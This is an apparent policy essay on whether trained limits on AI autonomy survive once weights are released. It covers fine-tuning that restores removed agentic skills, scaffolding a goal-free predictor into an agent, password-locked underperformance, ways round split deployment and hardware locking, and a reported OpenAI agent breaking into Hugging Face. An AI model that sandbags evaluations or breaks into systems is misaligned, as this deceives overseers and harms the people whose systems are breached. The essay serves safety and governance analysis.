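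O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. They found these models no more consistently resistant to fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies, which don't require any particular knowledge. Acting without asking is a general tendency, so filtering would probably do little to limit it in an agent.

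Some agentic skills are easier to filter out of training data than others. Tool calls have a precise format that appears in relatively few documents, so a filter could remove most of them. Noticing a mistake and trying something else would be harder to filter out, because it takes many forms and is common in ordinary text. Even if a model never learned the tool-call format, that might delay people who have the weights only briefly, since their scaffold can put an example in every prompt.

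### Leaving out only the agentic training

A more realistic plan is to pretrain on everything, teach the model to converse, and leave tool use and long tasks out of post-training. The table shows what someone with the weights would then have to add to get a working agent.

| Missing piece | Where a holder could get it |
|---|---|
| A scaffold | Published ones, or a few days of programming |
| Examples of tool calls | Any open-weight model that uses tools |
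| Records of long tasks | Public collections for coding; for other work, a stronger model with people to guide it |
| Tasks with automatic scoring, for reinforcement learning | Software projects that come with tests; much scarcer in fields where only experts can judge the result |
| Processors | Rented by the hour |

Data for teaching a model to act as an agent is easy to get, so withholding this ability has little of the protection that scarce data may give a filtered biology model. Records of agents at work are legal and harmless in themselves, and companies and universities publish them to help others build agents. The coding agent that cost about $9,000 to train started from a model that could already call tools. Training a model that had never learned to do so would cost more, but probably not thousands of times more. Withholding the ability would work best in fields where no public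 agent performs well.

The developer would also have to keep such records out of pretraining. Public collections of them may end up in any large crawl of the web, and OpenAI's experience with biology suggests that removing half would achieve little. A model trained intensively to solve mathematics and coding problems may also learn to plan, check its work and start again, even if it never uses a tool. Withholding agentic training should still last longer than training a model to ask permission, because the holder has to teach the model an ability, not just remove a restriction on one it already has. How much longer is unknown, and the developer would have to sell a model that can't do the work many customers now want.

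### Scientist AI

The most ambitious proposal is to build an AI that has no goals, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call Scientist AI. Bengio, a computer scientist, is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing the idea. He and his colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the means of acting on the world) and goal-directedness. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat each as a matter of degree and aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. The system would take a question and some context and return only the probability that a given answer is true.

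The design labels the goals in human writing instead of filtering them out. Software would turn the sentence "we must win this contract" into a record that a certain person wrote it on a certain date. The model would learn to explain why people write such things instead of continuing in the same voice. That requires training from scratch, but in the short term Bengio and colleagues plan to fine-tune an existing frontier model to screen the actions of other AI systems. Anyone who obtained those weights would have an ordinary frontier model with modified behavior.

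Their 2025 paper is frank about what a bad actor could do with the full version. The person asks the system what to do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. In symbols, a scaffold would choose

a* = the action a with the highest P(goal | history, a).

If the model gives three possible actions a 20%, 50% and 30% chance of leading to the goal, the scaffold takes the second, adds the result to the history and repeats. With ten options at each of 50 steps, that takes 500 questions. Considering every sequence of three actions before each step takes 50,000 questions, which is slow but easy to automate. An ordinary open-weight agent could propose the options. None of this changes the weights, so a holder would not have to fine-tune the system to undo its lack of agency. The design keeps the system's intelligence, which a holder could not easily supply.

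Bengio and colleagues answer that technical guardrails, security around the system and the law must prevent this kind of misuse. A copy of the weights would include none of these unless the developer had trained the technical guardrails into it, and they would then be another restriction built in by training.

LawZero's main result in 2026 is a mathematical safety case. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove, under stated assumptions, that

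P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

The paper groups possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. The paper does not measure either number, but argues that both should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers.

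Supporters see this as an advantage over today's assistants. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says developers train those assistants to please people, so the assistants in effect choose what to write for its consequences. A predictor without that training should have no hidden aims that someone could release by accident. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that accuracy and safety support each other, because the honesty that makes the system useful also makes sustained deception unlikely.

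Bengio and colleagues also respond to several objections in the 2026 paper. One is that a system trained to predict well might learn to steer the world towards what it had predicted. They reply that it learns from a fixed set of data and gets no reward when its forecasts come true. Another is that it might hold beliefs it never puts into words, a problem they accept they have only partly solved. They also specify what the labelling software must do but do not have a finished version, so much of the case depends on a component that does not yet exist.

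When someone else holds the weights, the conditions of the proof matter more than these objections. The proof covers a predictor that operates behind a guardrail and was never rewarded in training for real-world results. Anyone with the weights can remove the guardrail and start reinforcement learning right away. The paper leaves deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on the predictor outside its scope, and states that its guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor inside an agent.

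There is little evidence from working systems. LawZero lists an experiment in which ordinary open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion weights could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This is relevant to whether a model might detect that it is in training, but it doesn't show how long a lack of agency would last. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions of its safety case and is now working on agentic extensions of the predictor. If it can build good agents by adding only software, anyone else who has the weights can do the same.

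## Could an agreement rely on a trained limit, and how would anyone check it?

Suppose a law or treaty caps how autonomously AI may act, and a developer meets the cap through training. The agreement could rely on that limit only while the model stays on the developer's own servers, where nobody else can retrain it. Once others hold the weights, an inspector can test the model only as it is that day, and a holder can change it within hours. A sounder approach is to rate a model by what someone with a stated budget could modify it to do. EU rules tend toward this approach, but few developers report such tests.

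### What an inspection can establish

Suppose the cap allows a model to finish at most 30 of 100 long tasks without help, and an inspector runs the delivered model on all of them. If it finishes 40, the developer has broken the rule. If it finishes 5, the inspector has learned that this copy stayed under the cap with this scaffold and on these tasks. That result is useful if users cannot alter the model. But a better scaffold might raise the score, and a cheating developer could make the model show the skill only when given a password.

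The score of 5 does not apply to altered copies. The theorem-proving model would have passed almost any inspection for limits on tool use until Chung and colleagues restored the skill by fine-tuning it on 100 records. A certificate issued before the fine-tuning would still have been accurate about the original file, but it would not have shown what the new one could do. This is direct evidence about agency, although the model had lost the skill by accident and the test covered single tool calls, not long tasks.

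An inspector can at least check whether a particular copy of a model has changed by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from a file. Altering even one weight gives a different hash, so if the model running in a data centre has the same hash as the inspected one, the two files are almost certainly identical. This check works only if the developer or hosting company admits inspectors, and it can't detect an altered copy kept on another machine.

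Proof of training would let a developer show how it made the model, for instance that it left out certain data. According to Casper and colleagues, producing such cryptographic proofs currently takes far too much computing for a run with trillions of data points and billions of weights. Even a perfect proof would cover only the developer's training, not what a holder later did to the model.

The inspector could also try to restore the missing agency. If that works, it proves that the limit can be removed, and other people can confirm this by testing the restored model. A failed attempt is inconclusive, because another attempt might succeed.

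Repeating the attempt helps less than one might expect. If n independent attempts all fail, the chance p that another attempt of the same kind would succeed is, with 95% confidence, below the value given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n.

After 30 failures, the chance p that an attempt succeeds could still be 9.5%, which would give a holder who tried 20 times an 86% chance of at least one success. The bound also covers only attempts like the inspector's, and a holder may use different data. For instance, GLM-4.5 hardly improved after training on 10,000 existing examples of coding agents, but training on 78 longer records made it a much better agent. An inspector who had picked the larger dataset would have concluded that the model was hard to improve.

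### Rating a model by what a holder could make of it

An agreement could instead cap the score a model can reach after someone has spent a stated amount on it. Let R be the released model, A a score on agentic tasks and G a score for general ability. The rating for a budget b is

C(b) = the highest A(M) among all models M that b can buy, provided that G(M) ≥ (1 − d)·G(R).

This turns the restoration cost round, since it fixes the price and asks what level of agency that will buy.

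Nobody can compute C(b) exactly, because that would mean trying every possible method. Testers can find only the best result among the methods they tried, which is a minimum for C(b). An agreement therefore needs a safety margin m, so that a model passes only if

best result found + m ≤ cap.

With a cap of 30 tasks and a margin of 10, a model that finishes 24 tasks after the testers' best attempt to remove the limit would fail, because 24 plus 10 exceeds 30. Past underestimates give some idea of how large the margin should be. When other researchers reran one attack on TAR, the hardening method, their best run scored about 15 points higher than TAR's developers had reported, so a margin of 10 points would have been too small. That case concerned biology, and no comparable record exists for agency.

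The parties would have to settle five terms before anyone starts testing, or each side will choose whatever favours it.

| Term | What the agreement could specify | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $100,000 of computing, four engineers and three months | A cheap test passes almost any model |
| Data | Any public dataset, and any open-weight model as a teacher | Testers with poor examples underrate the model |
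| Scaffold | A named public scaffold, which testers may improve | A low score may reflect poor software |
| Tasks | Fields and lengths agreed in advance, with the tasks themselves kept secret | The developer trains the model to fail the known tasks |
| Permitted loss of ability | A maximum fall in general ability, or none specified if the tasks require finished work | Testers count broken models, or ignore useful specialists |

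The last term is the least obvious, because someone who wants an autonomous programmer may not care if the model loses its knowledge of chemistry. If the test requires working results, a generous limit is safer than a strict one.

The budget for testing a limit should depend on who is likely to hold the weights. Ten serious attempts on the scale of the attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, at $1 million each, would cost $10 million. Testers could try smaller budgets, such as $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, and see whether scores level off. Even if scores do level off, a method that only works at a larger scale might raise them again. If the testers succeed in removing the limit, they will also have made an unrestricted agent, which they must guard as carefully as any other dangerous model.

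If the developer first trained a capable agent and then restricted it, inspectors have an easier option. They can test the version from before the restriction and assume that a holder of the weights could get back to it. This requires no skill at fine-tuning and avoids the problem of failed attempts. The test could overrate the released model if the restriction erased some abilities, but that is a sensible risk given the evidence on restored abilities. It could also underrate the model, because a holder may improve the agent beyond the developer's version.

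Any rating also goes out of date as computing gets cheaper and better training data appear. A developer can withdraw a hosted model that fails a later test but can't recall published weights, so a rating for those weights has to allow for what the same money will buy several years after release.

### Who already tests after fine-tuning?

The closest thing to a legal requirement is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, under which developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate them for "systemic" (large-scale) risks. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Regulators will presume that companies which follow the code comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The duties began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

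The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers fine-tuning in two places. In one, it requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, and lists fine-tuning among the ways to do this, along with better scaffolds, tools and prompts. The list only gives examples, so a developer might claim that fine-tuning is optional. That would be hard to defend for an open-weight model, since anyone who misuses it can fine-tune it.

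Signatories must also make safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example from fine-tuning attacks, and take into account how they release the model. Hardly any trained safeguard on an open-weight model would meet this requirement if it were read strictly. A developer that publishes weights would do better to show that the risk is acceptable even if the safeguard is removed.

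Other parts of the chapter come close to rating a model by its potential. A signatory's report to the EU's AI Office must compare the risks a model poses when its safeguards are in place with those it poses when its abilities are fully drawn out. The safety margin must allow for tests that underestimate a model and for people who get around its safeguards. Independent evaluators should normally get access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and that access would make the shortcut described above possible.

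The chapter requires developers to consider the ability to operate autonomously, plan over long periods and use tools as possible sources of risk when they assess dangers such as loss of control, but it doesn't cap autonomy.

According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the exemption for free and open-source models does not extend to those with systemic risk, so these duties still apply to them. But signatories' duty to secure the weights ends when they publish the weights, and it never applies to a model less capable than one that is already open. If a risk is unacceptable, the remedies include withdrawing or recalling the model, but this would not affect copies people have already downloaded.

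Few developers describe tests of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares one leading model from each of eight companies with the code's standard. OpenAI mentioned custom post-training, including "helpful-only" versions without the usual refusals, but did not specify which tests used it. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind reported scaffolds, tools and repeated attempts, but no fine-tuning. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned none of these methods, according to the comparison.

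Testing a helpful-only model also reveals just what the developer's model can do when it doesn't refuse, not what it could do after further training as an agent. OpenAI's separate study of gpt-oss did include such training. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, and only the gpt-oss report described tests in which the developer tampered with the model. None of the reports mentioned training to resist tampering.

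A second table from the Future of Life Institute also shows that seven of the eight companies had released the weights of at least one model by November 2025, all without tamper-resistant safeguards. These counts are a year old and cover only what companies published. Some companies may have run tests they did not report, but an agreement can't rely on tests that nobody outside the company can see.

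### Why limits on training compute would miss it

Regulators often use the amount of computing in a training run to decide which models need attention. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Restoring the theorem prover's tool use took so little computing that it would not reach any such threshold.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The prover has 32 billion weights. Chung and colleagues trained it on 100 records for 128 passes and cut off any record at 16,384 tokens, so the training covered at most

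100 × 128 × 16,384 ≈ 210 million tokens.

The computing was therefore at most

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (2.1 × 10⁸) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is about 1/250,000 of the EU threshold. The true figure is lower, because many records will have been shorter than the limit. The estimate does not include the work of producing the records. The team used 32 high-end processors. If each performed 400 trillion operations a second, the training would take less than an hour and cost under $100 at $3 per processor-hour.

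Larger improvements would also go unnoticed. The recipe for training a coding agent for $2,000 takes 40 days on one processor. At the same speed, that is about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, still only about 1/7,000 of the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would not help much, because a limit low enough to cover the prover's restoration would also cover much ordinary business use. For example, a company that trained the same 32-billion-weight model for three passes on 100,000 of its own documents, each 1,000 tokens long, would use almost 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, more than it took to restore the prover. Adding fine-tuning to the computing already spent on the model would not work either, because 4 × 10¹⁹ operations would raise a total of 10²⁵ by only 0.0004%.

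Compute thresholds are still useful for finding the developers of powerful models, who can then be required to test their models, but the thresholds can't show whether someone has changed a model afterwards.

### Controls outside the weights

Since a holder can retrain the model, an agreement might depend on controls that the weights do not contain. Five are worth comparing.

| Control | What it prevents | What it costs | How a holder could defeat it |
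|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware locking | Running the model on unapproved machines | Specialised secure processors and a system for approving them | Extract the weights or keys from an approved processor |
| Split deployment | Running the whole model without the developer | A trip to the server for every token | Train replacements for the missing layers |
| Encrypted computation | Reading the weights or making useful changes to them | Far too much computing for a large model | Steal the key, or train another model on the outputs |
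| Weight security | Theft | Money, slower research and no open release | Recruit an insider or mount a stronger attack |
| Limits on processors | Running or retraining very large models | Checks on buyers and cloud customers, most of them harmless | Smuggle or rent processors, or copy the model into a smaller one |

Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure processors. If those processors also reject any weights the developer hasn't signed, a holder can't run a fine-tuned version on them. This would protect a trained limit from retraining, but the holder could still try to get around it with prompting or a better scaffold. Casper and colleagues expect the need for special hardware to put many people off, and think the method might suit only niche uses. A single successful extraction of the weights would also be enough to let an unlocked copy circulate.

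In split deployment, the developer publishes some of a model's layers and keeps the rest on a server, so it can monitor how people use the model and cut them off. The delay from contacting the server is a serious drawback for agents, which produce a lot of text. If each token needs a round trip of 50 milliseconds, a task of 100,000 tokens takes an extra 83 minutes. Someone who holds the published layers can also record the data sent to and from the server, then train new layers to imitate the hidden ones. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions. Nobody knows much about how the difficulty of reconstruction grows with the size of the model or the share that stays hidden.

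Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A developer could release an encrypted model and keep for itself the ability to encrypt inputs, so every use would need its cooperation. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, according to Casper and colleagues. The theorem prover is roughly a thousand times larger, and the largest open-weight models are far larger than the prover. All three methods would have to be in place before a full release, because they have no effect on ordinary weights that are already public.

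Good security is available now, but it works only for developers that keep their weights private. The EU code requires protection against non-state outside attackers, which it describes as roughly ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A hostile government could spend much more. Only the highest of RAND's five security levels is meant to stop a state that has made the theft a priority.

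Limits on processors can still have some effect after weights become public. Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per weight, so it needs at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The theorem prover would fit on one. Such limits could therefore hinder people running the largest models, or thousands of copies of a smaller one, but not someone running a single modest agent. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. The US has recently tightened its chip rules, as Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

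Control over a hosted model can be very effective. In June 2026, according to Khawam, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. No developer could switch off a model whose weights had been published. The drawback of such control is that a single official letter led to every customer losing access, including those in the United States.

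Of the five controls, only security and limits on processors work at the scale of today's leading models. An agreement that needs a firm cap on autonomy would have to keep the most capable models on guarded servers and enforce the cap there through permissions and monitoring. A trained limit could still reduce accidents, but the agreement should not rely on it to restrain anyone who gets the weights.

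### The case for open release

Keeping capable models on guarded servers would give up real benefits. Casper and colleagues credit open weights with encouraging innovation, spreading access and letting outsiders study safety on nearly the best models. They warn that keeping some models closed could concentrate a great deal of power. Openness also makes trained limits easier to check, because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the results. Researchers found most of the weaknesses in trained restrictions this way. Outsiders can test a closed model only as far as its developer allows.

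Many companies share this view. In July 2026 Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights, arguing that restrictions would weaken competition and push users towards Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed (EconoTimes, 2026, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*). The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, made a similar appeal in December and stressed lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Many of these companies have a commercial interest in the outcome because they sell or use open models, or sell the processors that run them.

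Open models can help defenders too. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, helped to contain it. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* adds that government agencies can adapt open models without depending on one supplier. It recommends that developers disclose their fine-tuning and that testers examine the whole system in high-risk uses, including its tools and permissions. These measures would help an honest organisation learn how its own agent will behave, but they would not reveal what a secretive holder had done with the same weights.

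Supporters of stricter rules reply that a safety review achieves little if a model that fails it can still be released. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls for a ban on dangerous models that fail review, whether open or closed, but acknowledges the common view that nobody could enforce one. Published weights spread around the world in minutes, so critics expect a national ban to stop mainly law-abiding companies and researchers. This is a good reason to test models before release, when refusing permission can still keep the weights from spreading.

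### What US rules require

The United States has no general requirement to test open-weight models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary arrangement that lets developers give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability, not of autonomy in general, determines which models qualify. Under the order, this part cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing of new models.

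In August the White House showed companies a framework for carrying this out, and it exempts open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the government might still review exempt models later if their abilities improve sharply. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covers, among other things, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

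An earlier export rule, from January 2025, also exempted open models. It required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of publishing open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. The department moved to withdraw the whole rule in May 2025. A new licensing scheme might also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building in safeguards for speech either way.

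Oddly, the government has restricted access to hosted models, which their developer can switch off, but not to open weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the practical reason that no one can contain open weights after publication. Export controls therefore suit them badly, and the decision to publish them matters more.

Foreign models complicate any national rule. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the world's default source of open weights and argues for a legal safe harbour for open models in the US. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In July, Uren thought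 it almost certain that Washington would put some Chinese technology companies on its trade blacklist (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). By mid-October, it had not blacklisted any developer of open-weight models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

Uren also reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. If both governments limited new releases, they would have a basis for an agreement, because most of the leading developers are in those two countries. But the models already in circulation would remain available, and any cap on autonomy set below what those models can do would be very hard to enforce.
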